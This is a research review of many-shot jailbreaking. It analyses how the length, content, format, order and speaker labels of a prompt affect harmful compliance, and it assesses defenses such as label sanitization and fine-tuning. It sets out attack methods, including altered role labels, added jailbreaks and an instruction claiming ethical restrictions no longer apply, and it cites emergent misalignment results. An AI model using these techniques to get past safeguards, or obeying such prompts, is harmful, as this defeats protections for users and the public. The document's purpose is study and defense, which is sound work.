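### The likelihood of one particular answer

For a yes-or-no question, the likelihood of the bad answer equals the likelihood of bad behavior, but this isn't true for a reply several sentences long. Anil and colleagues add up the negative log-likelihood of every token in the prepared reply, so the total includes the model's uncertainty about wording. The prepared replies also share a style, because the same helpful-only model wrote them. A model could learn that style from the shots, and the curve would then fall even if the model had been willing to misbehave from the start.

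*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with insults as the examples and used two other AI models to judge the replies. From 4 to 48 shots, the share of inappropriate replies rose from 42% to 96% or 97%, depending on the judge. Over the same range, the fitted line for the average negative log-likelihood per token fell by about a tenth at most. The prepared insults had become only slightly more predictable, even though nearly all the replies were now inappropriate.

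An exponent fitted to long replies therefore measures only indirectly how quickly behavior changes. The personality tests give clearer evidence of a model's tendencies because their answers are one word long. But they involve no dangerous knowledge, and a model that says "yes" to a psychopathic statement may only be following a pattern in the example answers.

### Harmless tasks, larger models and altered formats

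Power laws also appear in a model without safety training. Anil and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 examples from six ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the negative log-likelihood of the target answers followed power laws in the number of examples. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanism as other in-context learning.

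A shared shape is fairly weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because several different processes produce power laws. The similar exponents across four very different categories of policy-breaking request are more interesting. If safety training had suppressed a separate behavior for each category, there would be no obvious reason for them all to return at similar rates. The similarity fits one general process better. That process could be either learning from the prompt or the return of a single character who misbehaves in every category.

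Anil and colleagues also attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all of which had been through reinforcement learning. Larger models tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer shots to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. New learning would easily explain this, since larger models are often better at learning from examples, but so would revival, because a larger model may need fewer examples to infer which character it is supposed to continue.

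Whether larger models learn faster from examples may depend on the task and the model family. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula in which size affects only the floor of the curve, not the exponent, accurately fit results on tests of truthfulness and school mathematics. It did not fit results on the psychopathy questions.

Changing the prompt's format moved the intercept considerably on the insult data but barely changed the slope. Anil and colleagues swapped the labels that mark each turn as the user's or the assistant's, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because the altered prompts were unlike the conversations used in safety training.

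If that guess is right, weakened refusal explains part of the result, provided refusal is defined broadly enough to include refusing to insult. An unfamiliar format would lower the model's resistance at the start, and adding examples would then increase success at the usual rate.

In a related experiment, Anil and colleagues replaced the user and assistant labels with arbitrary words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the model's internal activity at each word came to resemble its activity at the proper label. This happened even when the assistant's turn came first, which never happens in normal use. Presumably no training document uses "orange" to mean an AI assistant, so the model must have learned the meaning from the prompt. But this learning concerns who is speaking, and it doesn't show that the model learned rudeness in the same way.

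### How training moved the curve

Anil and colleagues measured the curves at several points during safety training, tracking insults through supervised fine-tuning and both insults and deception through reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, making the harmful answer less likely at the start of the curve, but neither reduced the exponent.

A general change in randomness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the rise in the intercept. Reinforcement learning can make a model's choice of words more or less random, which changes the likelihood of every answer, harmful or not. But varying Claude 2.0's temperature, a setting that controls this randomness, moved the intercept much less than reinforcement learning had.

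The researchers next trained models against the attack itself. They collected prompts with up to ten shots, some harmful and some harmless, and always paired them with a harmless final answer. They used this data for supervised fine-tuning, then tested the model with up to 30 shots. The training made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but additional shots helped the attacker about as much as before. Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model, with many-shot prompts in place of the usual harmlessness prompts, gave the same result. The floor K didn't shift significantly in either case.

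Anil and colleagues published their curves without error bars, so it is hard to tell how large a change in the exponent they could have missed. A model trained on prompts of at most ten shots may also learn to resist only short attacks. The findings leave open whether a different kind of fine-tuning would work better.

A higher intercept may be enough to protect a model with a short context window, because the attacker runs out of room for examples. But attackers can lower the intercept again by adding a second, unrelated jailbreak to the many-shot prompt. When the researchers did this, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length they tested. On HarmBench, such combinations raised the success rate from 31% to around 40%.

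The exponent describes how quickly examples change the model's answers, so a steady exponent doesn't establish that the behavior survived training. Training that leaves in-context learning intact might leave the exponent unchanged whether or not the weights store the behavior. A model that had never learned to insult anyone could have a very high intercept and the usual exponent.

### A base model and its instruct version

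Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after this kind of training. They gave its base and instruct versions many-shot prompts drawn from three personality tests, a set of harmful requests, and two tests of ordinary abilities. They then fit the Bayesian law to each curve to separate the prior from the other quantities.

The instruct model had lower priors for the unsafe behaviors, but with enough examples, the estimated probability that it was performing the unsafe task rose to its maximum. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge". They suggest that developers may spend too little computation on instruction tuning, relative to pretraining, to change that knowledge.

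The fitted numbers do not fully support the word "merely". For harmful requests, b (the probability of a bad answer under the bad task) fell from 0.85 in the base model to 0.39 in the instruct model. For the personality tests, it rose from between 0.53 and 0.63 to at least 0.98. The fitted coefficient for the evidence from each shot also changed, falling by more than half on all three personality tests and more than doubling on harmful requests.

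Some of these changes may be artifacts of the fitting, since different combinations of parameters can produce nearly the same curve. The base model's performance also got worse in long prompts, which makes its parameters less reliable. But if b for harmful requests really fell by more than half, training did more than lower the prior. Even if the instruct model assigned a probability of 1 to the conversation calling for compliance, it would begin its answer in the expected way only 39% of the time.

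The test of harmful compliance is also very narrow. An uncensored model wrote the example answers, and every one began with "Here is how". Arora and colleagues measured only the probability of that opening in the final answer. A model could score well by copying those three words from the earlier answers, which induction heads are good at, and it could still refuse afterward. So the curve for harmful requests shows little about whether the model would have completed a harmful answer, and less about whether it still had the knowledge to do so.

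The Bayesian law is not clearly better than the other formulas either. Across seven instruct models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, its average error was 0.163 (as a fraction of the average measured probability). The error was 0.168 for the plain power law, 0.164 for the power law with an extra parameter, and 0.160 for a logistic curve. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. On harmful requests, every formula had an error above 0.5 for four of the seven models.

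The lack of a clearly best-fitting formula limits what we can conclude from the lower prior. The prior is a quantity in the Bayesian formula, and a logistic curve that fits the same data has none. In a logistic fit, safety training might appear as a later midpoint, which would not imply that a suppressed task remains in the weights. Both fits describe the same observation, that the instruct model needs more examples before it gives the unsafe answer.

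### A defense that changed the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* describes a defense for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that did flatten the curve. It combines input sanitization with fine-tuning. For sanitization, the company that runs the model strips the special role labels from user input, so an attacker has to invent imitation labels for the fake conversation. The fine-tuning used about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer, along with ordinary conversations and some number puzzles to preserve in-context learning.

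The researchers tested attacks of up to 48 shots on insults and two sets of harmful requests, and up to 28 shots on a third set. The fine-tuning data included other examples from the insults and set A, but none from sets B and C. For the longest attacks, the table gives the share of replies that the two AI judges considered appropriate, with a range where they disagreed.

| Test data | Original model | Sanitization only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
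|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set A | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful requests, set B | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set C | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Sanitization alone stopped nearly all the attacks with harmful requests, but many of the insults still got through. Sanitization may have worked partly because the model was small and had trouble recognizing the imitation labels as labels. A larger model might follow them easily, as the "banana" and "orange" experiment suggests.

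Fine-tuning also flattened the slope. On insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so additional examples no longer made the prepared insults more likely. On set A, the fine-tuned model still had a slope of −0.011, half the −0.022 with sanitization alone. The researchers estimate that the attack would begin to succeed on set A at around 256 shots, which would take about 32,000 tokens, four times the model's context window.

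The model kept its general ability to learn from a prompt. It did as well as the original on an artificial labeling task that required working out the rule from examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. The main drawback was in long, friendly conversations, where the judges preferred the original model's replies, though the new ones were acceptable.

This contradicts the earlier finding that fine-tuning does not change the exponent. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* attributes the difference to the imitation labels, which appeared in half of the attack examples used for training. Without them, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training data. The length of the training prompts may also matter, since they contained 8 to 65 shots, while Anil and colleagues used at most ten. It is unclear whether the method would work on a much larger model or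 against hundreds of shots.

### Whether a flat curve means removal

A lower exponent protects better than a higher intercept, but it would not show that the behavior is gone. Anil and colleagues found a flat slope for a behavior the model plainly had. After enough fine-tuning on harmless answers, adding harmless examples to the prompt no longer made harmless answers more likely, because the model had already learned to give them.

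In an abandoned version of the 2025 defense, the researchers also trained the model to predict the fake assistant's bad replies in some of the attack examples, hoping it would learn to distinguish the fake assistant from itself. This flattened the slopes very effectively, but they dropped the method because the model might have been learning to misbehave. Training the model to write bad replies is very unlikely to have removed its ability to write them, even though the measured slope improved.

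The defended model may learn to treat a transcript of bad answers as material the user supplied, with no bearing on how it should answer next. In the Bayesian law, each shot would then be weaker evidence for the bad task. The task could remain in the weights with its prior unchanged, and some other kind of prompt might still bring it out.

Deleting part of a network can leave most of a behavior recoverable. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. They set these weights, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, to zero. The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers, even when a jailbreak supplied the first words of a harmful answer. But fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the behavior. Orgad and colleagues infer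 that pruning disrupted the production of harmful text without erasing the knowledge behind it.

A convincing test of removal would therefore have to include retraining. If the defended model relearned the behavior no faster than a similar model that never had it, the claim of removal would be much stronger. Yang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their two copies of Qwen1.5 and found a difference that ordinary safety tests had missed. The 2025 study of many-shot defenses measured resistance to prompts but did not establish whether the behavior had been removed.

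### Newer models

These curves come mostly from models released in 2023 and 2024, and developers have had time to respond. In Anthropic's announcement of the attack, Anil and colleagues called it "not trivial to deal with" but reported that the company already had some mitigations. The plain version of the attack also required API access, because the ChatGPT and Claude apps did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

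*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) still uses 256-shot prompts as a baseline for newer attacks on models with large enough context windows. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tests its defense against many-shot jailbreaking and similar attacks on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two small open models. The defense lowered success rates, so at least some of these models were vulnerable to at least some of the attacks, but this doesn't show how success grows with the number of examples for each model.

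Dai and Patel's tests on open models are more informative because GPT-OSS-20B resisted the attack, which shows that a model can learn from its prompt without being vulnerable at 128 shots. None of these tests covers the leading commercial models of late 2026, so we can't infer from them whether those models fail as Claude 2.0 did.

### Which explanations the curves can separate

The curves are evidence that weakened refusal is not the whole explanation. Insults and personality answers follow the same kind of power law as harmful requests, though they give a model nothing to refuse. Length alone also seems insufficient, because examples from a single unrelated topic failed in the test on deception.

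For requests that a model would normally refuse, the curves can't show how much of the effect comes from weakened refusal, because each new shot adds a harmful example and lengthens the prompt. The effect of unfamiliar labels suggests that a prompt's form can weaken trained restraint somewhat, even if the examples account for most of the success. To separate the effects of length and content, researchers would need to compare prompts of equal length with different content.

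The curves do little to settle whether many-shot jailbreaking revives suppressed behavior or teaches new behavior. Suppose safety training raises the intercept and leaves the exponent unchanged. Both accounts can explain this. If the examples revive old behavior, training has made that behavior less probable, but the examples are still evidence for it. If they teach new behavior, training has given the model a stronger habit of behaving well, and the same learning process needs more examples to overcome it. The comparison with the base model has the same problem. Few people would doubt that a base model can produce insults, but the instruct model might be using its general ability to follow a pattern rather than the old tendency to insult.

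A more useful curve would come from an otherwise similar model that had never learned the behavior. If the jailbreak needed no more examples to work on that model, we wouldn't need a stored behavior to explain it. If it needed more, the gap between the curves would give some idea of how much the earlier learning contributed.

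## Experiments with harmless, repeated and meaningless context

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a prompt's length from that of its content. They filled prompts with harmless answers, essays or dummy text, and found that these were often as effective as harmful examples at getting past refusal. They conclude that length is the main cause, but their tables support a narrower claim, that harmless text can weaken refusal in some models, mostly when another part of the prompt already invites misbehavior.

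### Eight kinds of filler

Kim and colleagues tested instruct models from Meta's Llama 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They collected harmful requests, discarded those that models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o would answer when asked directly, and kept 50. Each prompt consisted of an instruction, then filler of up to about 128,000 tokens, then one of the requests. GPT-4o judged whether the answer was harmful.

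The harmful examples came from public safety data sets, and the harmless ones from a public collection of ordinary tasks such as translation, arithmetic and general knowledge. Examples were about 250 tokens long, so 512 of them filled the context. Some prompts repeated a single example over and over. Others contained essays by the programmer Paul Graham, or Lorem Ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text, either as prose or laid out as questions and answers.

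With essays as the filler, success rose and then fell as the context grew. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests at 512 tokens, 22% at 2,048, 44% at 8,192, 14% at 32,768 and none at 131,072. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 3% to 91% and then fell to 15% over the same range. Many other combinations of model and filler also had an early peak and a decline, and in some, success rose sharply again once the context was full.

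The table compares the fillers on three models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it shows the highest rate across all lengths, because almost nothing worked on that model at full length. Without filler, the rates were about 2%, 3% and 10%.

| Filler | Llama-3.1-8B, best length | Llama-3.1-70B, full length | Qwen2.5-7B, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful examples | 10% | 85% | 87% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 28% | 68% | 50% |
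| Varied harmless examples | 22% | 33% | 71% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 33% | 79% | 4% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 36% | 85% | 8% |
| Essays | 44% | 15% | 68% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 40% | 76% | 10% |
| Meaningless prose | 42% | 95% | 18% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, all the other fillers succeeded more often than varied harmful examples. On the 70B model, Lorem Ipsum and endless repetition did about as well as harmful examples. The Qwen2.5-7B results don't fit the claim that length is what matters, because success ranged from 4% to 87% across fillers even though the full-length prompts all contained roughly the same number of tokens. That model seems to have needed varied, meaningful text.

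Kim and colleagues also varied the number of examples at a fixed length, by filling the context with 128 long examples or 2,048 short ones. At full length, attacks using either set or the standard 512 examples succeeded 80% to 88% of the time on Llama-3.1-70B, which supports their view that length matters more than number. But at about 16,000 tokens, attacks with 16 long examples succeeded 2% of the time and those with 64 medium ones 1%, while those with 256 short ones succeeded 54% of the time. Either the number of examples or their brevity made a large difference there.

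### What harmless filler implies

If harmless filler works as well as harmful examples, both revival and new learning become doubtful explanations. Correct answers to arithmetic questions are no evidence of a badly behaved assistant, essays contain no assistant at all, and neither contains any harmful behavior to learn. Of the three explanations, only weakened refusal predicts harmful answers after 8,000 tokens of essays.

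But the argument only holds if harmful examples work, and they barely worked on Llama-3.1-8B. At best, they succeeded on five of 50 requests (10%), while varied harmless examples succeeded on eleven. Meta had also reported fine-tuning Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, which put harmful examples at a disadvantage. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how the attack works on a model without that defense.

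Where harmful examples succeeded, their content often mattered. Kim and colleagues write that harmless examples had the higher success rate in Llama models at all lengths, but their table shows the reverse for the 70B model at full length, where harmful examples succeeded 85% of the time and harmless ones 33%. Results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also suggest that content mattered. Success with essays peaked at 49% and then dropped below 1%. At 512 shots, varied harmful examples still succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 3% for a repeated harmless example.

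Two fillers could also reach the same success rate by coincidence, for different reasons. An essay might make a model worse at recognizing that a request is harmful, while harmful examples might show it that such requests are answered in this context. All 50 requests were ones that a model should refuse, so these experiments don't test whether essays would make a model insult someone who asks about opera.

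### The instruction at the start

Much of the early peak seems to come from the instruction. In one instruction, Kim and colleagues described a helpful chatbot. In another, they told the model that its ethical restrictions no longer applied and that it should answer everything. They also used a more aggressive public jailbreak. They used the instruction that lifted the restrictions for all the filler comparisons because it showed the rise and fall most clearly.

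With the ordinary chatbot instruction, the early peak disappeared. With up to 128 shots, harmful examples succeeded at most 6% of the time in each of the six main models. At 512 shots, success jumped to 92% in Qwen2.5-7B and 78% in Llama-3.1-70B, but was 22% in Qwen2.5-14B and under 5% in the other three. So a long many-shot prompt can jailbreak some models even with the ordinary instruction. Kim and colleagues did not test whether an equally long prompt of essays can do the same, which is the comparison we would want.

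More harmful examples could even undo a jailbreak. With the aggressive instruction, Llama-3.1-8B answered 28% of the requests with no examples, 93% after two harmful ones, and none after sixteen or more. If the examples were teaching new behavior or reviving suppressed behavior, adding more of them should have made the model answer more requests, at least if it had no special training against this attack.

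The rise and fall may occur because the instruction comes first and the request comes last. A blatant jailbreak directly before a harmful request may make the model more likely to refuse. A little text in between might make the connection less obvious, while a lot would weaken the instruction's influence. This is a guess, but it would explain why a single harmless example raised success on Llama-3.1-70B from 3% to 83%. The example was only about 250 tokens long, too short for a long-context effect.

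### What the success rate measures

A success rate that rises and falls is compatible with the smooth power laws of Anil and colleagues, because those laws described the likelihood of prepared answers rather than the success rate. Kim and colleagues measured both quantities in Llama-3.1-8B. As they added shots, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer fell steadily, while the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range.

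A low success rate doesn't always mean that the model refused. Very long prompts may leave a model unable to answer coherently, and the judge would presumably count an incoherent answer as safe. The judge might also have counted enthusiastic but useless agreement as a success, because it was instructed that a model that agreed to a request had probably given a harmful response.

Kim and colleagues' use of public data sets is another weakness. Developers use similar collections for safety training, so the models may already have learned to refuse when they see such material. Anil and colleagues instead had a model write new examples. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could explain why some of their results differ, and that many-shot attacks may depend on harmful text the model has not seen before. If so, their harmful examples were weaker than those in the original attack,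 and harmless filler could more easily work as well as they did.

### Refusal in long harmless contexts

Later studies left out the permissive instruction, and some still found that harmless text weakens refusal. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined 80 harmful requests with long, harmless passages on related subjects. As the passages got longer, the attack success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mistral-7B also refused less, but the attack success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%, apparently because the model became worse at carrying out the task.

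These results don't support the idea that length alone is enough to cause the effect. When Shah and colleagues replaced the related passages with irrelevant web code, the effect on Llama-3.1-8B was much smaller. The researchers suggest that the model largely ignores irrelevant text, so its attention stays on the request. Textbook-style passages on a related subject could also make the request look like schoolwork.

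The request's position also mattered, as the attack worked best when the request came before the long passage and much less well when it came at the end. A many-shot prompt ends with the request, so the effect that Shah and colleagues found would be weakest there and is unlikely to explain most of that attack's success. Their comparison fits this on only one of four models. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, many-shot prompts succeeded 50% of the time and harmless passages 29%, but harmless passages did better on the other three.

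Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated the effects of length and dilution more cleanly, but they tested safety classifiers, the models that developers use to flag unsafe text. They hid an unsafe passage in Wikipedia text and ran 15 classifiers on the result. On average, the classifiers caught 76% of the unsafe cases at 256 words and 25% at about 32,000. When the researchers instead filled the same space with copies of the unsafe passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the unsafe passage being a smaller share of the text, and a smaller part came from length itself.

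If refusal in chat models behaves similarly, dilution would explain the odd result on Llama-3.1-8B, because essays surround one harmful request with thousands of harmless words, whereas harmful examples keep the whole prompt obviously harmful. But dilution can't explain why harmful examples worked so well on Claude 2.0, since nothing in those prompts diluted the harm. The analogy is also limited because a classifier scores the entire text, while a chat model mainly responds to the last message. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) provides some evidence of a similar process inside a chat model, reporting that long stretches of harmless reasoning weaken the internal signal for refusal in Qwen3-14B.

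Newer models mostly still respond safely when the harmful request is easy to recognize. For one condition in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) inserted 100 harmful requests word for word into the text of old books. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100% with no book text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash dropped to 55%.

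The high averages somewhat overstate the models' safety. Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it got the top score for fulfilling the request, so partial help counted as safe. Models may also have missed some of the requests. GPT-OSS-20B correctly described 95% of comparable harmless procedures when there was no surrounding text, but only 75% at 64,000 tokens. Even so, a general collapse of refusal in long contexts would have lowered the averages noticeably.

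Longer context can also make a model refuse more. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks that required tools, and added up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80% and fell sharply, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but to half the original rate according to its results.

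Grok 4 Fast refused less in that test but did not become more dangerous, because by 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals. *LongSafety* (2025) tested 16 models on more natural tasks, with an average of about 5,400 words of context. Most gave safe responses less than 55% of the time, and good results on short prompts did not reliably carry over to long ones. Longer inputs and related text made responses less safe. Long context can therefore weaken refusal, but the effect varies a great deal between models, and related text seems to weaken refusal more than random text does.

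Dai and Patel varied the order of 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples while keeping length and content fixed. In the three models that many-shot prompts affected, compliance was 13 to 35 percentage points higher when the harmful examples came last than when they came first. A simple effect of length would not produce this difference. In models that process images and text, Zhang and colleagues likewise report that jailbreaks succeed more often as the share of harmful examples rises, but the harmless examples they describe are mostly refusals. The models might therefore comply less because they imitate those refusals, so the result tells us little about the effect of ordinary helpful answers.

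### Strengthened helpfulness

Harmless examples could raise harmful compliance even if safety training isn't wearing off, by strengthening the model's general habit of helping until it outweighs the exception for harmful requests. Kim and colleagues found some evidence for this in Llama-3.1-8B, where harmful examples worked better on the base model but harmless examples worked better on the instruct model.

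The result for harmful examples is unsurprising, since Meta trained the instruct model to resist them. The result for harmless examples is more informative. Their effect was stronger after instruction tuning, which suggests that they drew on something the tuning had added, probably helpfulness. If they had brought back a behavior from pretraining, the base model should have shown it at least as clearly, because no safety training had suppressed it there.

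Results from the 70B model also support the idea that harmless examples strengthen helpfulness. One harmless example raised its success rate from 3% to 83%, while one Lorem Ipsum example raised it only to about 5%. The two were about the same length and had the same format, so the sensible question and answer seem to have made the difference. But after eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate was higher with Lorem Ipsum (40%) than with harmless answers (22%). Neither Lorem Ipsum nor essays show anyone being helpful, so strengthened helpfulness can't be the whole explanation for the effect of filler, though it may explain the effect of harmless question-and-answer pairs in some models.

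The base-model comparison is also weaker than it looks. It covers only one small model, and a base model can have a low success rate without resisting harmful requests. After a long list of translation exercises, it might respond to a harmful request by rambling or inventing another exercise, and the judge would call that safe. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows how often a response can be harmless without being a refusal. On unsafe prompts, a classifier judged 62% of the responses that did not refuse to be harmful. When the researchers supplied different opening words, that share ranged from almost zero to 89%. Some of the apparent rise in willingness after instruction tuning could therefore just be a better ability to answer questions.

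Dai and Patel found the opposite effect in the same instruct model. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 33.8% of their harmful requests. With 64 examples, a quarter of them harmful, compliance was about 10 percentage points lower. The trend was similar with harmless examples from three different sources, including a set they made by rewriting harmful requests as innocent ones with the same sentence structure. An unusual topic or style in the harmless examples therefore probably does not explain the difference.

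The two teams chose their requests differently, which probably explains part of the conflict. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that models already refused, so compliance had almost no room to fall. Dai and Patel included many requests that Llama would answer, so they could detect a protective effect. The permissive instruction may matter even more. After an instruction to answer everything, a series of helpful replies could look like obedience to that instruction, whereas in an ordinary conversation the same replies suggest a normal, well-behaved assistant. Dai and Patel also presented their examples as earlier turns of the conversation, while Kim and colleagues typed the speaker labels into the prompt.

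In another of Dai and Patel's tests, every example answer began with the label "Answer:". Llama-3.1-8B copied the label in 87% of its refusals, so learning from examples doesn't by itself stop a model from refusing. Gemma-4-31B almost never copied the examples' format when it refused, as if refusing had overridden the rest of the prompt.

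## Whether examples on one topic change behavior on another

Attackers often can't write good examples of the answer they want, since anyone with hundreds of accurate answers about a dangerous subject would have little need to ask a model about it. Anil and colleagues tried prompts whose examples concerned a different kind of harm from the final question. If such prompts work, the model can't be copying its answer from the examples, so it must be picking up something more general, such as a willingness to help with anything. That willingness could belong to a character the model learned in pretraining, or the model could have inferred it from the transcript.

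### Transfer between kinds of harm

In the main test, every final question was about deception, a category that included disinformation and fake reviews. The examples were either all about deception, all about discrimination, or a mix of every harmful category except deception. The mixed examples worked about as well on Claude 2.0 as the deception examples. The discrimination examples failed.

The results for the other categories were less clear. Anil and colleagues left each category out of the examples in turn and asked the model questions about the missing one. In most cases the attack became weaker, although its success still rose with the number of examples. So matching examples usually contribute something that mixed ones lack.

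As in the lock-picking case, any facts in the answers about deception must have come from the model's weights. But many questions about deception require little specialist knowledge, and the scoring measured whether the model refused, not whether its advice would work.

The result is weaker evidence about where the tendency to answer came from. Mixed examples could bring back a character who helps with any kind of harm, or they could teach the model that the assistant in this transcript answers everything. The failure of the narrow examples fits both accounts. Examples about discrimination can't change the odds between a character who misbehaves only on discrimination and one who misbehaves on everything. If the narrow character starts out ten times as probable, the general one stays at about 9% of their combined probability, however many of these examples are added. Adding one example about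 violence that is a hundred times more probable under the general character would raise its share to about 91%.

On this view, success with narrow examples should level off at a low rate, and adding a few examples from another category should be enough to raise it. Anil and colleagues compared only the extremes, examples from one category against examples from all the others, so their test doesn't show whether a few would be enough. Even if a few were enough, the same arithmetic would apply to a model choosing between a narrow rule and a general one that it had just worked out from the prompt.

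The form of the answers may also matter. In the samples Anil and colleagues published, the answer about discrimination is a short essay defending a prejudice, while the answers in the other categories are numbered instructions. A model that had learned to write prejudiced essays would not necessarily start giving instructions. The mixed examples may therefore have worked because some of them had the right form, rather than because they were varied. A comparison with examples on a single topic, such as illegal goods, whose answers were all instructions would have been useful.

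### Other tests of varied examples

In the HarmBench replication, Anil's team again found that varied examples mattered. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim and colleagues compared varied harmful examples with six single-topic sets, including cybersecurity, privacy and discrimination, and found no consistent advantage for the varied set. They suggest that their use of public data sets may explain why their result differed.

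Their permissive instruction may be another reason, because it already describes an assistant who answers everything, so varied examples could add little. Harmful examples of any kind also barely worked on some of the models, so no set could do much better than another. The two results from Anil's team therefore deserve more weight, though both come from Claude 2.0.

The idea that examples need not match the request is older than many-shot prompts. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, attacked four models with up to 20 examples. They picked 20 harmful requests at random from AdvBench, a public set of about 500, and got harmful answers to them by attacking a small open model. They used the same examples against every request. On AdvBench, GPT-4 answered 1% of requests harmfully after five examples, 46% after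 ten and 81% after twenty.

Some of the 20 examples may have resembled the test request, and Wei and colleagues did not compare related examples with unrelated ones. Their results on HarmBench are better evidence of transfer, because those requests came from a different collection. GPT-4's rate rose from 11% with no examples to 65% with 20, and a small Llama 2 model's rose from 3% to 50% with 10.

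Wei and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a mixture of harmful and safe components, as Wolf and colleagues do in their theorem. Wei's proof assumes that a single harmful component covers every kind of request. If that assumption were right, enough examples about discrimination would also get the model to answer questions about deception, and in Anil's test they didn't. This counts against the simplest version of revival, in which safety training suppresses one general bad mode and any bad example helps to restore it. The result is still consistent with a version in which the model has several bad modes, some narrower than others.

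Good behavior also transfers between requests. When Wei and colleagues began the conversation with two refusals of other harmful requests, the success rate of one automated attack on the Vicuna model fell from 60% to 4%. Anil and colleagues found that the same defense did little against a long prompt, reducing the success rate of a 205-shot attack only from 61% to 54%.

### Bad advice and unrelated questions

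All these tests ended with requests that a model should refuse, so the examples might only have stopped the model from refusing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, asked mostly innocent questions instead. They studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad examples lead to broad misbehavior. Researchers first found it in fine-tuning, when models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

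Each prompt contained eight pieces of bad advice, either about risky investments or about extreme sports. One version presented them as an assistant's answers to users' questions, followed by a new question and a space for its answer. The other presented the same answers word for word as excerpts from documents, without the users' questions. Liu and colleagues drew ten separate sets of eight for each subject and tested each set on 64 questions. Another model judged the responses, counting a coherent response as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

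On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the financial advice led to misaligned answers 30.6% of the time when it appeared as an assistant's replies and 0.6% when it appeared as documents. For sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical danger, so the researchers also looked at 35 strictly unrelated ones, on subjects such as wishes and philosophy. The rates hardly changed, at 28.6% and 1.1% for finance and 31.4% and 1.4% for sports. Human raters who didn't know which version had produced an answer found nearly the same gap.

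One question was about feeling isolated after a move abroad. After the assistant-style examples, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home, but after the documents, its reply was sympathetic and suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

The effect depended on whether the prompt presented the harmful advice as behavior to continue. Both prompts were short and contained the same advice, so if exposure to harmful text were enough, the documents would have had a similar effect. Weakened refusal can't easily explain the result either, because a model has no reason to refuse a question about loneliness.

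### What made the model continue

Liu and colleagues next took one set of eight financial answers and varied only the presentation.

| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned answers from Gemini |
|---|---|
| Assistant's answers, with a space for the next one | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as case reports | 0.8% |
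| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format had almost no effect by itself, and documents became the most effective version once the prompt asked Gemini to imitate them. With the bad advice, the request to imitate raised the rate from about zero to 54.3% for both subjects on the strictly unrelated questions. When the researchers replaced the bad advice with sound advice of nearly the same length, the rate was zero with or without the request.

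Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern. A model told to continue in a harmful or safe style gives answers in that style. The first row of the table is the most informative about in-context learning because its prompt contained no request to imitate anything.

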